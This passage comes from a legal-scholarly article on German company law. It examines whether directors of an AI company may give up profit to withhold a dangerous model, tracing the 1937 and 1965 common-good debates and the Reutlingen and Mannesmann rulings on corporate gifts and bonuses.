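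This would remove one reason to release a dangerous model, but it would not oblige directors to hold the model back. The company could still use its revenue to build larger models, and its managers might want to beat a competitor even if they earned nothing extra from it. The ministries are still considering whether to require a sustainable or public-minded purpose, and whether to let founders make other provisions, such as the business object, unalterable. If founders had that option, they could permanently exclude autonomous weapons, but a general commitment to AI safety would still need a purpose clause.

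The form would also suit few developers of large models. Members could not sell their membership, and investors could neither share in the profits nor buy control. A developer that needs billions for computing power would have to borrow at ordinary interest rates, find donors or fund its growth from earnings. Relying on earnings would give its managers a new reason to release products early.

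## What the removal of the common-good clause in 1965 shows

If an AG's articles do not mention the public, its board has to rely on the Act, and section 76(1) does not specify whose interests the board should serve. The rule it replaced, in force from 1937 until the end of 1965, required German boards to serve the workforce and the public. The legislature dropped that wording, and both sides of the debate cite the change. One side argues that the old duty still applies implicitly, so the board of the AI company has statutory authority to consider the interests of people outside it. The other argues that parliament abolished the duty and left the public's interests to other laws.

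### Rathenau and the "enterprise in itself"

German lawyers usually date the argument from 1917, when Walther Rathenau, chairman of the supervisory board of the electrical company AEG, published *Vom Aktienwesen*, an essay on stock corporations. He argued that the large company had outgrown its origins as a private venture for profit and become part of the national economy. In his view, it belonged to the community and increasingly served public interests, which gave it a new right to exist.

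Rathenau's practical aim was narrower. Fleischer explains that he mainly wanted to protect the majority of shareholders, and with it the company's survival, against minorities who pursued their own profit without restraint. He distinguished shareholders who hold their shares for a fair return from speculators who hope for a quick sale, and opposed stronger rights for small shareholders. An obituary describes AEG meetings at which his father defended a low dividend against a shouting crowd.

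In 1927 the Berlin lawyer Fritz Haussmann accused Rathenau of wanting to protect the "enterprise in itself" (*Unternehmen an sich*) even against the majority of shareholders. The phrase does not occur in Rathenau's essay, and he could not reply because he had been murdered in 1922. Critics went on to use it against managements that kept themselves in power with multiple-vote shares and the proxy votes of banks. In a chapter of *Naturrecht und Staat in der Neuzeit* (2013), edited by Eisfeld, Otto and colleagues, the legal historian Bernd Mertens calls the "enterprise in itself" a phantom doctrine created by its critics. Most company lawyers of the Weimar Republic rejected the idea of a company's interest detached from its shareholders.

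According to the same chapter, founders of an AG in Prussia needed a state licence until 1870, and an 1845 instruction allowed officials to grant one only if the company's purpose was useful to the public. Railway companies had to set their fares so that the annual return did not exceed 10 per cent of their capital. The state could also withdraw a licence for overriding reasons of the common good. All this ended when the legislature abolished the licence and made the supervisory board compulsory, with the task of monitoring management in the shareholders' interest. This history is therefore evidence that the state, acting from outside the company, protected the public, but not that directors had a duty to do so.

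### Two accounts of the 1937 clause

Section 70(1) of the Stock Corporation Act of 1937 required the management board to run the company as demanded by the good of the business and its workforce and by "the common benefit of people and Reich". It called the workforce the *Gefolgschaft*, a Nazi term meaning followers, and did not mention shareholders.

Some writers see the clause as a product of the Weimar debate. Their best evidence is the Justice Ministry's explanation of its 1930 draft Act. The ministry considered that the interests of the enterprise as such deserved as much protection as those of the individual shareholder, and reminded shareholders that a modern AG also has to serve the general interests of the people. Lieder's *Einleitung*, the introduction to a recent commentary on the Act, still treats the 1937 Act's concessions to Nazi ideology as superficial.

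Mertens (2007), in *Das Aktiengesetz von 1937*, argues that the clause has a Nazi origin. He traces the wording to a committee of the Academy for German Law, which the new regime had set up. In 1934 the committee proposed a section whose first sentence made the board the Führer of the company and whose second set out whose good the board had to serve. The Economics Ministry had the first sentence struck out, but the second became law almost unchanged. The clause resembles a labour statute of January 1934, under which employers as leaders and workers as followers were to work together for the benefit of people and state. In their commentary, Schlegelberger and Quassowski, two Justice Ministry officials who had helped to prepare the Act, based the clause on the principle that the common benefit comes before self-interest, a slogan from the Nazi party's programme.

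Mertens has the better evidence on the wording. Neither the 1930 draft nor its 1931 successor contained a common-good clause. The Weimar reformers wanted to strengthen shareholders, whereas the Academy's committee declared in 1936 that its main aim was to bring Nazi ideas into company law. The other account is right on the more general point that Germans were discussing the public role of large companies well before 1933.

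The clause's origin matters today because of how lawyers read it at the time. According to the commentaries that Mertens cites, the board always had to give priority to the benefit of people and Reich, as the regime defined it. It could not favor the business in one case and the public in another. This reading fits neither the shareholder view nor the plural view, so anyone who now argues that the clause lives on must mean a revised clause, without the ranking and with a democratic public in place of the Reich.

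The 1937 Act also created the independence on which Habersack bases his argument that boards do not serve shareholders alone. Before 1937, the general meeting could instruct the management board, and the articles could give the supervisory board the same power. The Weimar drafts would have kept both rules. The 1937 Act abolished them and allowed the dismissal of board members only for grave cause. The government of the time explained the duty to serve workforce and public as a consequence of these wider powers, and so connected the board's independence with a public purpose. In 1965, parliament kept the independence but removed the words that stated the purpose, which makes it harder to infer that purpose from the board's independence now.

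### A clause that courts hardly applied

On paper, a company that ignored the clause risked dissolution. Under section 288, the Reich Economic Court could dissolve an AG that endangered the common good at the economics minister's request, and the shareholders received no compensation. A gross breach of "the principles of responsible economic management" was enough, even if the company had broken no law, and the government's explanation of the Act counted the duties in section 70 among those principles.

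Mertens thinks the mere threat of dissolution would normally have made a company part with a director whom the authorities disliked. Fleischer describes the sanction as a dead letter for the common-good clause. Both can be right, because no court would have had to rule if companies gave in to the threat. But Mertens infers this effect from the wording of the Act, and almost no reported cases deal with the clause.

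A 1938 ruling even points the other way. Although the regime preached the common benefit, the Reichsgericht held that the board of a cooperative breaches its duty of care if it exceeds the limits in the cooperative's articles to serve the general public. However, cooperatives have their own statute, and this board had overstepped its articles. The directors of the AI company do not overstep theirs merely by delaying a model. The ruling strongly supports holding a board to its articles, but it is poor authority for a general ban on considering outsiders.

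The clause remained in force after the war, again with little effect. In 1958 the Hamburg senate and the city's chamber of commerce argued that the shipping line HAPAG did not serve its shareholders alone, because it was a symbol of the city and had to consider Hamburg's reputation. The best occasion to test the clause was the 1962 dispute between Volkswagen and Economics Minister Ludwig Erhard over higher car prices.

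According to cabinet minutes that Fleischer quotes, Erhard reported on 14 May that talks with Volkswagen's chief executive had failed and that the government now stood "without weapons". Chancellor Adenauer had heard that the company had already sold 120,000 cars at the new price, and he wanted to let the matter rest. In the weekly *Die Zeit*, a commentator named Wendt asked whether the common good was just whatever the government of the day imagined it to be. He found nothing in the Act that required a company to sacrifice its own interests to the common good. He thought the only legal question was whether the price rise was a serious enough breach to justify dismissing the board.

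The dispute is useful evidence about proposals to restore such a clause to the Act. A duty to serve the common good was in force, a minister thought a board was violating it, and his government was a large shareholder, yet he could not make the board give way. A similar clause would probably do little to stop an AI company that wanted to release a dangerous model. Volkswagen's board wanted to earn more, so the dispute does not show whether a board willing to take a loss for the common good could have used the clause to justify it.

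### The reform of 1965

While Erhard was appealing to the common good, his government was trying to remove the common-good clause from the Act. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Aktiengesetzes* (1962) opens with a letter of 3 February 1962 in which Erhard, as deputy chancellor, sent parliament the bill for a new Act. He made his television appeal seven weeks later. He may have seen no contradiction, since the government did not regard the public's interests as irrelevant to boards.

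One task of the reform was to reword a clause associated with the Nazi period. Fleischer describes a fierce dispute in which the participants drafted and dropped several versions. A motion in the Bundestag's legal committee would have required the company to run its business with regard to the good of its employees, the shareholders and the general public, but it failed. The legislature kept only the beginning of the old sentence, which said that the board must manage the company on its own responsibility.

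The most important document is the government's explanatory memorandum. As Mertens reports it in his chapter in Eisfeld and colleagues, the government considered it self-evident that the board had to take account of the interests of shareholders, employees and the general public, and therefore saw no need to say so in the Act.

The general public includes people who have no tie to the company, so the memorandum covers strangers whom an AI company's model might endanger. It also describes a duty, which is more than most supporters of the plural view claim. But a board can take account of an interest and still decide against it. The government did not explain how much weight the public should get, or whether a board may accept a lasting loss for the public's sake.

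### Whether the old clause lives on

Koch, Raisch and Schilling are among those who think the clause still applies in substance. They argue that parliament removed the embarrassing wording but kept the rule, because the government had explained that the rule was obvious. The bill offers some indirect support for this. The 1937 Act had a similar provision, which required the supervisory board's share of the profits to be in proportion to what the company spent on its workforce and on institutions serving the common good. The government dropped that provision too, but explained in the bill that it had gained no practical importance and that companies' social spending was high enough without it (Deutscher Bundestag). The drafters thus dropped this provision as unnecessary, but left out the board's duties towards the public because, they said, everyone already accepted them.

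Rittner and Schmidt-Leithoff are among the critics of this reading. Courts apply the Act, not the memorandum, and parliament did not adopt a motion that would have named the public. An unwritten duty to serve outsiders also fits poorly with the general aim of the reform. According to *New German Stock Corporation Law*, an early account for American readers, critics had accused the 1937 Act of favouring management over shareholders, and the new Act was expressly meant to make shares more attractive. The failed motion is weaker evidence than it looks, however, since members could have voted against it either because they disagreed with it or because they agreed with the government that it was unnecessary.

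A legislature that wanted to keep the clause could do so, and Austria kept a version of it. Austria had taken over the German Act after the annexation of 1938 and replaced it in 1965, the same year as West Germany. Section 70 of the new Austrian Act requires the board to manage the company for the good of the enterprise, taking into account the interests of the shareholders and employees and the public interest. A 1957 draft had placed the public interest on the same level as the good of the business. Critics objected that the public interest should limit what boards do, not be one of their aims, and the final wording is more cautious.

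Those who deny that the clause survives in German law can argue that German legislators had the same choice as Austrian legislators and decided differently. Those who think it survives can answer that the Austrian text and the German memorandum have almost the same content, so the two countries differed over drafting rather than law. The comparison slightly favors those who deny that it survives, because only an Austrian board can cite a binding text.

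Mertens objects to the surviving clause for another reason. The government of the 1960s saw the 1937 Act as the final stage of reforms that began around 1925, and denied that its innovations were typically Nazi. It therefore never examined the purpose of section 70. Mertens considers it more than unfortunate to base a modern duty on the continued force of such a provision, though he leaves open whether boards must consider the public for other reasons.

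This is a strong objection to invoking the old clause, but even if section 70 no longer has legal force, one can still treat the memorandum as evidence of what the government in the 1960s expected of boards. Haubold takes roughly this position, deriving a permission from the materials but no surviving duty. Spindler's commentary supports the plural view but rejects the argument from the old clause, so the plural view does not depend on the clause's survival.

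Fleischer concludes that the materials do not reliably show whether the clause was meant to continue in substance. He cites another commentator's remark that lawyers use them "as needed", for or against. His caution is justified on whether directors have a duty to consider the public. But the materials suggest that directors may do so, since a government that thought such consideration obvious can hardly have meant to forbid it. The materials do not show whether directors may give up profit permanently, which is what the AI company's board most needs to know.

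### Dissolving a company that endangers the common good

Section 396 of the present Act succeeded the old section 288. It lets a court dissolve an AG whose directors endanger the common good by breaking the law, if neither the supervisory board nor the general meeting removes them. The court can do this only if the highest competent authority of the federal state where the company has its seat applies for it.

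During the reform, the government and the legal committee both referred to this provision, and the committee concluded from it that an AG has to fit in with the interests of the general public. Writers who believe that a common-good duty survived can add that the legislature would hardly have threatened a company with dissolution for harming the public if the public's interests had no place in company law.

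Schmidt-Leithoff and Mertens reply that section 396 applies only to unlawful conduct, whereas the dispute about section 76 concerns choices the law leaves open. If the AI company endangers the public by releasing a model in breach of a statutory ban, the state may be able to have the company dissolved, but section 396 does not apply to a legal release, even a very dangerous one.

The reply is convincing, and the history strengthens it. The 1937 Act allowed a company to be dissolved for irresponsible management even if it had broken no law. In 1965 parliament required a breach of law, as the Weimar drafts had. It thus removed the common-good duty and the sanction for lawful conduct that harms the public at the same time. This does not prove that boards are barred from considering the public, but section 396 is better evidence for the duty of legality than for any wider duty.

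### The Code's definition

The Act no longer describes the board's aim, so the commission that writes the German Corporate Governance Code has tried to describe it for listed companies. The Code's first version bound the board to the company's interest and to increasing the enterprise's sustainable value. In 2009 the commission replaced this with the preamble's wording about continued existence and sustainable value, which it tied to the principles of the social market economy. It put the reference to stakeholders in a separate passage on the management board.

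Later versions combine the two passages in the preamble. In 2022 the commission also added that a company's activities affect people and the environment, and that both boards take this into account within the framework of the company's interest. This addition matters for AI safety because the people a company affects may have no other connection to it. But a board can't use it to determine whether the company's interest includes protecting strangers, because the board is to consider them only as far as that interest allows.

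The legal objection is that a commission cannot change the Act. Windbichler, whose textbook Fleischer cites, considers the 2009 wording a defensible interpretation of section 76 but not the only possible one. In her view, the commission exceeded its powers by presenting this interpretation as existing law. Haubold adds that under Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, parliament itself has to decide essential questions, and that the commission lacks the democratic legitimacy to decide the purpose of every listed company.

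Defenders of the Code can say that it only makes explicit what most commentators already read into the Act, but in that case it adds no authority of its own. The directors of a listed AI company could still cite it to show that they reasonably believed the public's safety to be relevant to the company's interest. A court could accept that belief as reasonable and still hold that the Act does not allow a permanent loss. Most unlisted developers cannot rely on the Code even to show reasonable belief.

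## Whether a goal with no identifiable beneficiary can count

Suppose criminals use the AI company's model to defraud pensioners in Chile. The pensioners have never worked for the company, lent it money, bought anything from it or lived near its offices. When the board decides whether to release the model, nobody knows who the victims will be. The board can protect them only if it may look beyond the shareholders and also count people whose only connection with the company is the harm they may suffer.

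German law most strongly supports including employees' interests in the company's interest, and its support tends to weaken as beneficiaries become more distant and harder to name. But it weakens unevenly. For example, the Basic Law expressly mentions future generations but has no comparable clause on protecting people in other countries.

### People with a tie to the company

Employees are the easiest case because they elect part of the supervisory board in larger companies, the Code's preamble mentions them, and hardly anyone denies that the board may consider them. Contracts also tie creditors clearly to the company, but creditors often have an interest in profit, so a lender may well prefer that the AI company release its model.

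Neighbours of a factory or data centre have no contract with the company. They are connected to it by living where its noise, fumes or traffic reach them. A company can recognise such a connection in its articles, though few do. According to figures Bachmann cites, only three of the 47 largest Swiss stock corporations referred to social responsibility in their articles. The clauses of Nestlé and Novartis mentioned only sustainable value creation, while Zurich Airport committed itself to considering local residents.

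On a narrow reading, the company's interest includes only the interests of groups like these. The Code's preamble supports this reading, because it refers to groups "connected with the enterprise". The method of balancing interests supports it too, since a board can hardly balance an interest that nobody holds. Employees can tell the board how much a night shift bothers them and accept a bonus in return, but nobody can say on humanity's behalf how much extra risk would be acceptable in exchange for a cheaper medical AI model.

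Older case law fits the narrow reading but is only weak evidence for it. Krause explains in *Was liegt im Interesse der Gesellschaft?* that these cases involved direct stakeholders whose tie to the company was evident, in disputes over minority rights, the company's assets and conflicts of interest. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether people with no tie to the company count.

The neighbours also make it hard to defend a strict requirement that beneficiaries have a tie to the company. If residents count because the company's noise disturbs them, it is not obvious why a pensioner defrauded with the help of the company's AI model should not count. A supporter of the narrow reading can answer that the residents are a limited group that the board can identify and consult, whereas a product on the internet can reach anyone, so treating its effects as a tie would exclude nobody.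 That is a good practical reason for caution, but it strangely implies that a danger no longer counts once it threatens enough people.

### The general public

Fink and Oswald support a wide reading. They doubt that current law limits the subjects a board may consider, because Article 14(2) of the Basic Law concerns the public good as a whole and not only other people's basic rights. A concern therefore does not need constitutional rank to count. Their main example is nature, which a board may protect even though German law does not treat it as a holder of rights. They also expect the clause to cover conflicts between business and society that nobody can yet foresee, since courts can adapt how they interpret the constitution.

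This only partly answers the claim that an interest needs a holder. Fink and Oswald give nature weight because it shapes everyone's surroundings, so people still benefit. The same is true of AI safety. If a model raised the number of fraud victims in a country from 1,000 to 1,100 a year, the extra 100 victims would be real, although nobody could say, even afterwards, which of the 1,100 they were.

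The wide reading is weakest in its legal basis. Most writers reject the argument from Article 14(2), and those who rely instead on the board's independence have no text that shows how far the board's discretion extends. The government's 1965 memorandum gives some support because it mentions the general public, but it does not settle who that includes. Krause warns against reading something into the company's interest and then claiming to have found it there, and this applies to anyone who reads AI safety into such an open term.

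A Hamburg case shows how a court treated the common good in a dispute over nuclear power, a dangerous but legal technology. In the 1980s the city appointed Günther Jansen, the energy minister of neighbouring Schleswig-Holstein, to the supervisory board of HEW, an electricity company that generated 79 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power. Jansen was campaigning for Germany to abandon nuclear power soon, and a minority of shareholders applied to have him removed. Bachmann recounts that the Higher Regional Court removed him in 1990 because the exit he wanted would have cost HEW billions.

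The court held that Jansen could not set a "common good" against the investors' interest in returns, but that opposition to nuclear power did not in itself justify removal. In its view, the supervisory board has to work out the company's interest itself, and members with different interests may take part.

The ruling is a problem for the wide reading because the court did not allow a public concern to be weighed openly against returns. However, the case concerned a politician who was campaigning against the company's main source of electricity, not a board that held back one product. The ruling suggests that a critic of powerful models can sit on the AI company's supervisory board, but that someone who campaigns for a ban on the company's main business may have to leave.

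### People in other countries

The German word for "the public" (*Allgemeinheit*) has no fixed geographical scope, and its meaning probably depends on the statute. Under section 51(2) of the Fiscal Code, an organisation that does charitable work abroad qualifies for tax relief only if the work benefits people living in Germany or could improve Germany's reputation. This is presumably because German taxpayers pay for the relief, so the rule is weak evidence of what "the public" means when a company spends its own money.

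The Supply Chain Act protects people abroad more directly, because its duties extend to foreign suppliers. However, it covers only the steps up to delivery to the final customer, so it can help a miner who digs up metal for the AI company's chips but not a pensioner defrauded by a user of the model.

Some company lawyers also consider people abroad. Mittwoch (2022), in *Nachhaltigkeit und Unternehmensrecht*, argues that sustainability extends the idea of justice across borders as well as over time. As an example of the harm companies can do far away, she cites the East India trading companies' part in the Bengal famine of 1770, in which about ten million people died. Krause regards the public onto which companies shift their costs as global. Bachmann leaves foreign matters out of his analysis and remarks only that international solutions are preferable. Mittwoch and Krause give good moral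 and economic reasons for counting people abroad, but these reasons do not establish that "the good of the company" already includes them.

Someone could use an AI model to attack hospital computers in any country, so a board that holds the model back to protect the German public also protects people abroad. Whether the board may consider people abroad therefore matters only when a measure helps nobody in Germany. Suppose the company spends €2 million on testing its model in a language that hardly anyone in Germany speaks. If it sells the model where people speak that language, it has a commercial reason for the tests. If it earns nothing there, the board must rely on the wide reading, and neither the Act nor the Code expressly confirms that the wide reading extends that far.

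### Future generations and the climate ruling

Article 20a of the Basic Law requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly out of responsibility for future generations. On 24 March 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court relied on this clause in holding the Federal Climate Change Act partly unconstitutional. The Act set emission reductions up to 2030 but did not sufficiently regulate reductions after that. To limit warming, the world can emit only a limited further amount of greenhouse gas, so the more people emit before 2030, the harsher the restrictions on everyone's freedom must be afterwards. Fink and Oswald note that the court derived concrete targets from the basic rights that secure freedom, read together with Article 20a.

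The complainants included young people who would live under those later restrictions and had rights of their own. The court explained that people not yet born have no such rights, but that the state must still protect them. This is strong evidence that German law can protect an interest before anyone exists to hold it. The court was more hesitant about foreigners, leaving open whether Germany's duty to protect applies to the complainants who lived in Bangladesh and Nepal.

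However, the ruling binds the legislature, not companies. Bachmann infers from it that the law must specify who has to do what to limit emissions, which is almost the opposite of leaving the choice to each board. He also quotes a commentator who advised companies that still use fossil fuels to expect new legislation and warn in their risk reports that their business model is in danger. That is a commercial reason, which even the shareholder view accepts.

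The ruling is hard to apply to AI. Article 20a protects the natural foundations of life, so it might cover a model that helps someone poison a river, but not one that helps someone ruin a bank. Mittwoch points out that the court drew on the findings of numerous expert bodies, but no such body can tell a court how much more AI risk can be taken. The court's reasoning about freedom fits better, because a company cannot take back a model's parameters once it has published them, and later generations will have to live with the result.

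Bachmann's own argument offers a less ambitious way to include future people. He concedes that responsibility for future generations is an ethical premise and not self-evident, but says the law has to reflect such premises as long as most decision-makers in politics and business believe them, even mistakenly. His principle that a company should not profit at other people's expense also applies regardless of when those people live. Krause thinks this principle almost exactly matches the definition of sustainability that the Brundtland Commission, a United Nations body, gave in 1987, which is to meet present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs.

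### Humanity as a whole

If people in Germany, people abroad and future generations all count as beneficiaries, humanity includes no one else. Extinction would also prevent later generations from existing, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a loss to anyone. A board does not have to settle that question, because it can justify preventing extinction by the interests of the people who would die.

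A more practical objection is that protecting humanity is not a company's job. Mittwoch contrasts two company lawyers on this point. In 1984 Gunther Teubner called for a concept of the company's interest that takes account of processes in society as a whole. In 2003 Wolfgang Zöllner wrote that the demand for businesses to help secure society's future, and not only satisfy consumers, sounded as if it came from another planet and had no chance of wider acceptance.

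Zöllner's prediction now looks wrong, at least for the climate. Mittwoch reports that by 2020 Habersack saw a change in general opinion, citing European reporting rules, the EU's plans for sustainable finance, and more alert consumers and employees. But Habersack's evidence concerns sustainability, which legislators had taken up by then. It does not show a similar change of opinion about whether companies should protect humanity from AI.

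Bachmann argues that even a threat to the whole earth would justify only targeted changes to company law. Smaller threats have already led to exceptions. German courts hold shareholders liable, despite limited liability, if they destroy their own company's existence, and in the financial crisis the legislature suspended basic rules of company law to save the financial system. Bachmann rejects the inference that a larger threat justifies greater interference. He is writing about legislators, and the AI company's board does not need a change in company law to delay a product. Still, his argument is a reason to doubt that a large enough danger gives directors powers they would otherwise lack.

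### Lists that might limit the goals

A board that may serve the public still needs to know which goals qualify. Fink and Oswald consider a complete list hardly possible, because what deserves attention changes with time and society. They start from section 289c of the Commercial Code, introduced in 2017, which lists topics that certain large companies must report on. In their view, the list shows what the legislature considers especially important but needs additions. Their example of a gap is the ethical use of technology, which progress in civilian and military AI has brought back into public debate.

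AI safety would fit some of the five topics, but only in part:

| Topic in section 289c | What could fit | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A model that helps someone poison a river | A model that helps someone commit fraud |
| Employees | A tool that endangers the company's own staff | Harm to people who work elsewhere |
| Social matters | Harm to communities where the company operates | Small harms to people all over the world |
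| Human rights | A model that helps a regime find and kill its critics | Minor financial losses |
| Corruption and bribery | A model that helps officials hide bribes | Almost every other danger |

Of the listed topics, human rights fit best, since the worst AI accidents would cost lives. Krause notes that the listed topics are only a minimum. But the legislature designed the list for fairly predictable harm. Under the 2017 rules, a company had to describe significant risks from its business, products and services that would very likely have serious negative effects. Many people in AI safety worry most about rare disasters, and a one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe would not have met that threshold.

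Harbarth, whom Fink and Oswald cite, suggests section 52 of the Fiscal Code as a further guide. It lists the purposes for which an organisation can obtain charitable status, and several could cover AI safety, such as research, crime prevention, accident prevention and civil protection. Section 52 also reverses the tie requirement, because an organisation does not serve the public if only a closed group, such as a family or a company's workforce, can benefit. However, section 52 governs tax relief, which is available only for selfless activity. It is good evidence of what the legislature regards as useful to the public, but not of what a profit-seeking company may spend its money on.

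Neither list expressly mentions AI safety or rules it out. If AI safety qualifies under "human rights" or "accident prevention", so do most other good causes, and the list hardly limits the board. Fink and Oswald concede that there are too many possible concerns to survey, which makes it hard for directors to know what the law allows. They would keep the wording open and have the legislature check regularly whether to name further concerns.

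### Disagreement among supporters of AI safety

Directors who all want AI to benefit humanity can still vote against each other on every release. One may want to hold powerful models back until researchers understand them better. Another may want to publish them so that no single company controls the technology. A third may want to build them as fast as possible because a careless competitor might otherwise build them first.

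Bachmann describes a similar conflict within climate policy, where cleaner production in one place can cause higher emissions elsewhere. He explains that the Stock Corporation Act deals with such conflicts by procedure, leaving the balancing to the management board and subjecting the board to rules of governance. This procedure also determines who decides about AI safety. But a board that wants to protect the climate can estimate and compare the emissions under each plan, while the directors of the AI company may not even know whether a measure makes the world safer or more dangerous.

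A goal can count even if its beneficiaries disagree about what they want. Employees disagree about whether they prefer higher wages or safer jobs, and the board may still consider their interests. However, employees have elected representatives who can work out a common position. From the 1950s to the 1970s, German reformers discussed giving seats on supervisory boards to the public as well. Bachmann advises restraint about such seats for climate groups, partly because it is hard to devise a way to choose representatives for so varied a group. Choosing representatives for humanity would be even harder.

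The board can reduce the problem by choosing a narrower goal. People who disagree about much of AI policy, including whether the world should develop powerful models more slowly, can agree that a company should not help anyone build a biological weapon. If the board delays a model because tests showed that it gives useful advice on such weapons, it can point to a specific harm that most people want to prevent. A delay meant to slow the whole industry relies instead on a disputed theory of how to protect humanity.

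### A company's own products and the worldwide cause

"AI safety" can mean that a company's own products do not harm people, which an AI company pursues when it tests a model, fixes its faults or holds it back. It can also mean that the development of AI goes well for the world, which the company pursues when it funds research at an independent institute, campaigns for a treaty or gives its safety tools to competitors.

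A board can describe the potential victims of an unsafe product, even if it cannot name them. A carmaker that tests its brakes does not know which pedestrian the tests will save, but the testing still has beneficiaries. Victims also have a legal claim under section 823 of the Civil Code, which requires anyone who negligently injures another person's health or property to pay compensation, whether or not the two had any earlier connection.

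Bachmann cites the rules on such claims to support his principle that a company should not profit at others' expense. He treats this principle as a limit on the pursuit of profit itself, so the board can consider people harmed by the company's own AI model without first showing that the company's interest includes humanity.

Some kinds of product safety are even easier to justify. Fink and Oswald mention the careful handling of other people's data, which affects each person's right to control information about themselves. Because a breach can lead to claims for damages, they expect that respecting this right will largely coincide with the company's interest in profit. The less likely a victim is to have a claim, the more the board has to rely on Bachmann's principle or on a right to serve the public.

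The worldwide cause has much weaker support. A grant to an institute abroad may protect people from other companies' models even if all the AI company's own products are safe, so it is closer to a donation than to taking care with one's own product. To justify the grant, the board would need the wide reading or a clause in the articles. Krause describes a view that would help, which is that companies are part of the real world and therefore share responsibility for helping to rebuild the economy as well as for reducing the environmental damage they cause. He expected essential sustainability goals to become an integral part of the company's interest as European sustainability rules grew denser. But those rules did not concern AI, and the EU has since cut them back.

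Suppose a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, so the harm will happen even if the AI company holds its own model back. Bachmann's principle still gives the board a reason to hold it back, because the company would otherwise earn money by exposing strangers to danger. The board would find it harder to defend the decision as a contribution to humanity's safety, because it could not show that the decision made anyone safer.

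Conversely, a board might want to release a risky model because the €50 million it expects to earn would pay for research that makes all AI safer. If the research succeeds, it may benefit more people than the model harms. But Bachmann's principle counts against the release, because the company would be raising money for its good cause by putting strangers at risk without their consent.

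## How much profit directors may give up

Even if the company's interest can include the safety of strangers, the AI company's board needs to know how much profit it may give up to protect them. The closest rulings are about gifts and bonuses. Most come from criminal trials, where judges had to decide when generosity with a company's money becomes an offence.

### Three payments to a football club

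In the leading case (BGH 2001), the chairman of Südwestdeutsche Verkehrs AG, a regional transport company wholly owned by the state of Baden-Württemberg, gave the state's transport minister DM 45,000 (about €23,000) in cash. The minister wanted the money for SSV Reutlingen, a football club in financial trouble, and was about to become both the club's president and chair of the company's supervisory board.

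In mid-1995 the chairman handed the minister DM 20,000 in a plain envelope at a hotel. He gave him another DM 15,000 in a restaurant in 1996 and DM 10,000 in 1997. The chairman took the money from a petty-cash account outside the main bookkeeping and recorded it as support for the club's youth work. The trial court could not find out what happened to the first sum. The minister gave the other two to patrons who had lent the club money, to keep their goodwill towards the club.

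The company could hardly afford to give money away. It reported surpluses of DM 253,000 to DM 351,000 a year between 1994 and 1996, while the state paid in several million marks a year to cover its accumulated losses.

The regional court in Offenburg convicted both men of breach of trust (Untreue, section 266 of the Criminal Code), which means harming assets that one has a duty to look after. It fined the chairman DM 13,500 and the minister DM 26,000, partly for other spending, such as the chairman's use of company money for his secretary's holiday on Norderney. The Federal Court of Justice upheld the convictions over the football payments but sent the total fines back for recalculation, because in a separate order the same day (BGH 2001) it had provisionally dropped charges over a donation to the Pope and travel to Rome.

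### Why a board may give money away

The regional court had held that a gift is lawful only if it has some connection with the business. The defendants argued that a company may also spend money without any benefit to itself, even anonymously. The federal judges gave boards more freedom than the regional court had, but did not fully accept the defendants' argument.

Company lawyers no longer dispute that an AG may support charity, culture or sport. The publicity value of a gift can seldom be measured in money. If the law allowed only gifts that directly raise profits, boards would have to stress the selfish motive behind every good deed. A company also needs the backing of everyone it deals with to succeed in the long run, so nobody can draw a sharp line between altruism and long-term self-interest. A board may therefore give money solely to improve the company's social acceptance.

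The judges concluded that a board has broad discretion over how much it spends on social purposes and over "which profits it forgoes for ethical reasons". No other passage in the rulings described here fits an AI company that holds back a model as well as this one. But the case was about cash gifts, so the judges did not need to rule on forgone profits.

The words also follow from an argument about indirect benefits, part of which the judges took from an article by Fleischer, who supports the moderate shareholder view. On that view, the ruling means that a board must be able to hope for a benefit, though it need not prove one. The judges did say that where a gift has no visible link to the business, the board must be guided by the possible gain in public standing or in the workforce's respect for management. A supporter of the plural view can answer that "ethical reasons" is not a natural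 way to describe public relations.

Directors have limited discretion over gifts and must give as carefully as a trustee handling other people's money. They may follow their own political convictions or their love of art, but the looser the link between the cause and the business, the less discretion they have and the more open they must be within the company. A director may not decide alone on a larger gift if it is doubtful whether the gift serves the company or if it satisfies that director's private tastes.

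The BGH named four signs that a gift is a serious breach of duty:

- The cause is remote from the company's business object.
- The amount is unreasonable in view of the company's earnings and assets.
- The decision is not transparent inside the company.
- The motive is improper, especially if the director is indulging a purely personal preference.

The football payments showed all four. The defence argued that the first payment had at least secured the minister's goodwill. The judges replied that looking after a state-owned transport company was part of the minister's job anyway.

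Deiters accepts only the second sign as a test of whether a purely charitable gift was wrong. A chairman who expands the company out of vanity owes no damages when the expansion fails, if it was a defensible business decision. A board can also make a sensible decision in secret. On this view, motive and secrecy are evidence about the director's fault, not about the decision. This is logically neat, but it undervalues openness, because the supervisory board cannot stop a bad decision it does not know about.

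### Bonuses that brought the company nothing

In February 2000 the management of Mannesmann AG, which had fought a takeover by the British telecommunications company Vodafone, agreed to Vodafone's terms. A committee of the supervisory board then awarded the chief executive, Klaus Esser, a bonus of about €16 million for his past work, in addition to nearly €15 million in severance pay under his contract. Four other members of the management board received between €770,000 and €1.89 million each, although two of them had joined the board only days earlier. A shareholder with 10 per cent of the capital had suggested the bonuses, and Vodafone's management had agreed to them.

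The BGH explained in 2005 that a supervisory board may pay a bonus that a contract does not provide for if the company gets a reasonable advantage in return, usually by showing the recipient or other managers that exceptional work is rewarded. But the takeover was settled, Vodafone would set the strategy, and the leading managers were expected to leave. On the facts found at the trial, the bonuses could no longer motivate anyone or improve the company's reputation. The judges called such a payment, whatever its size, a waste of the assets entrusted to the supervisory board. They overturned the acquittals and ordered a new trial, which ended without convictions after the defendants agreed to make payments.

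The judges based this on a general rule of private law that anyone who manages other people's assets must act exclusively in the owner's interest and may not give those assets away to no purpose. A supervisory board therefore cannot reward a loyal employee out of pure gratitude, as a sole trader can.

A literal reading of the rule would forbid much of what the Reutlingen ruling allows, because every donation is a certain loss. Deiters writes that it is not obvious why directors may give presents to the public but a supervisory board may not give presents to directors.

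The Mannesmann judges did not draw that conclusion. They called the Reutlingen facts in no way comparable, and read the earlier ruling as a guide for gifts whose benefit nobody can measure exactly. They did not rule on a suggestion that a court should acquit as long as an offsetting benefit merely seems possible.

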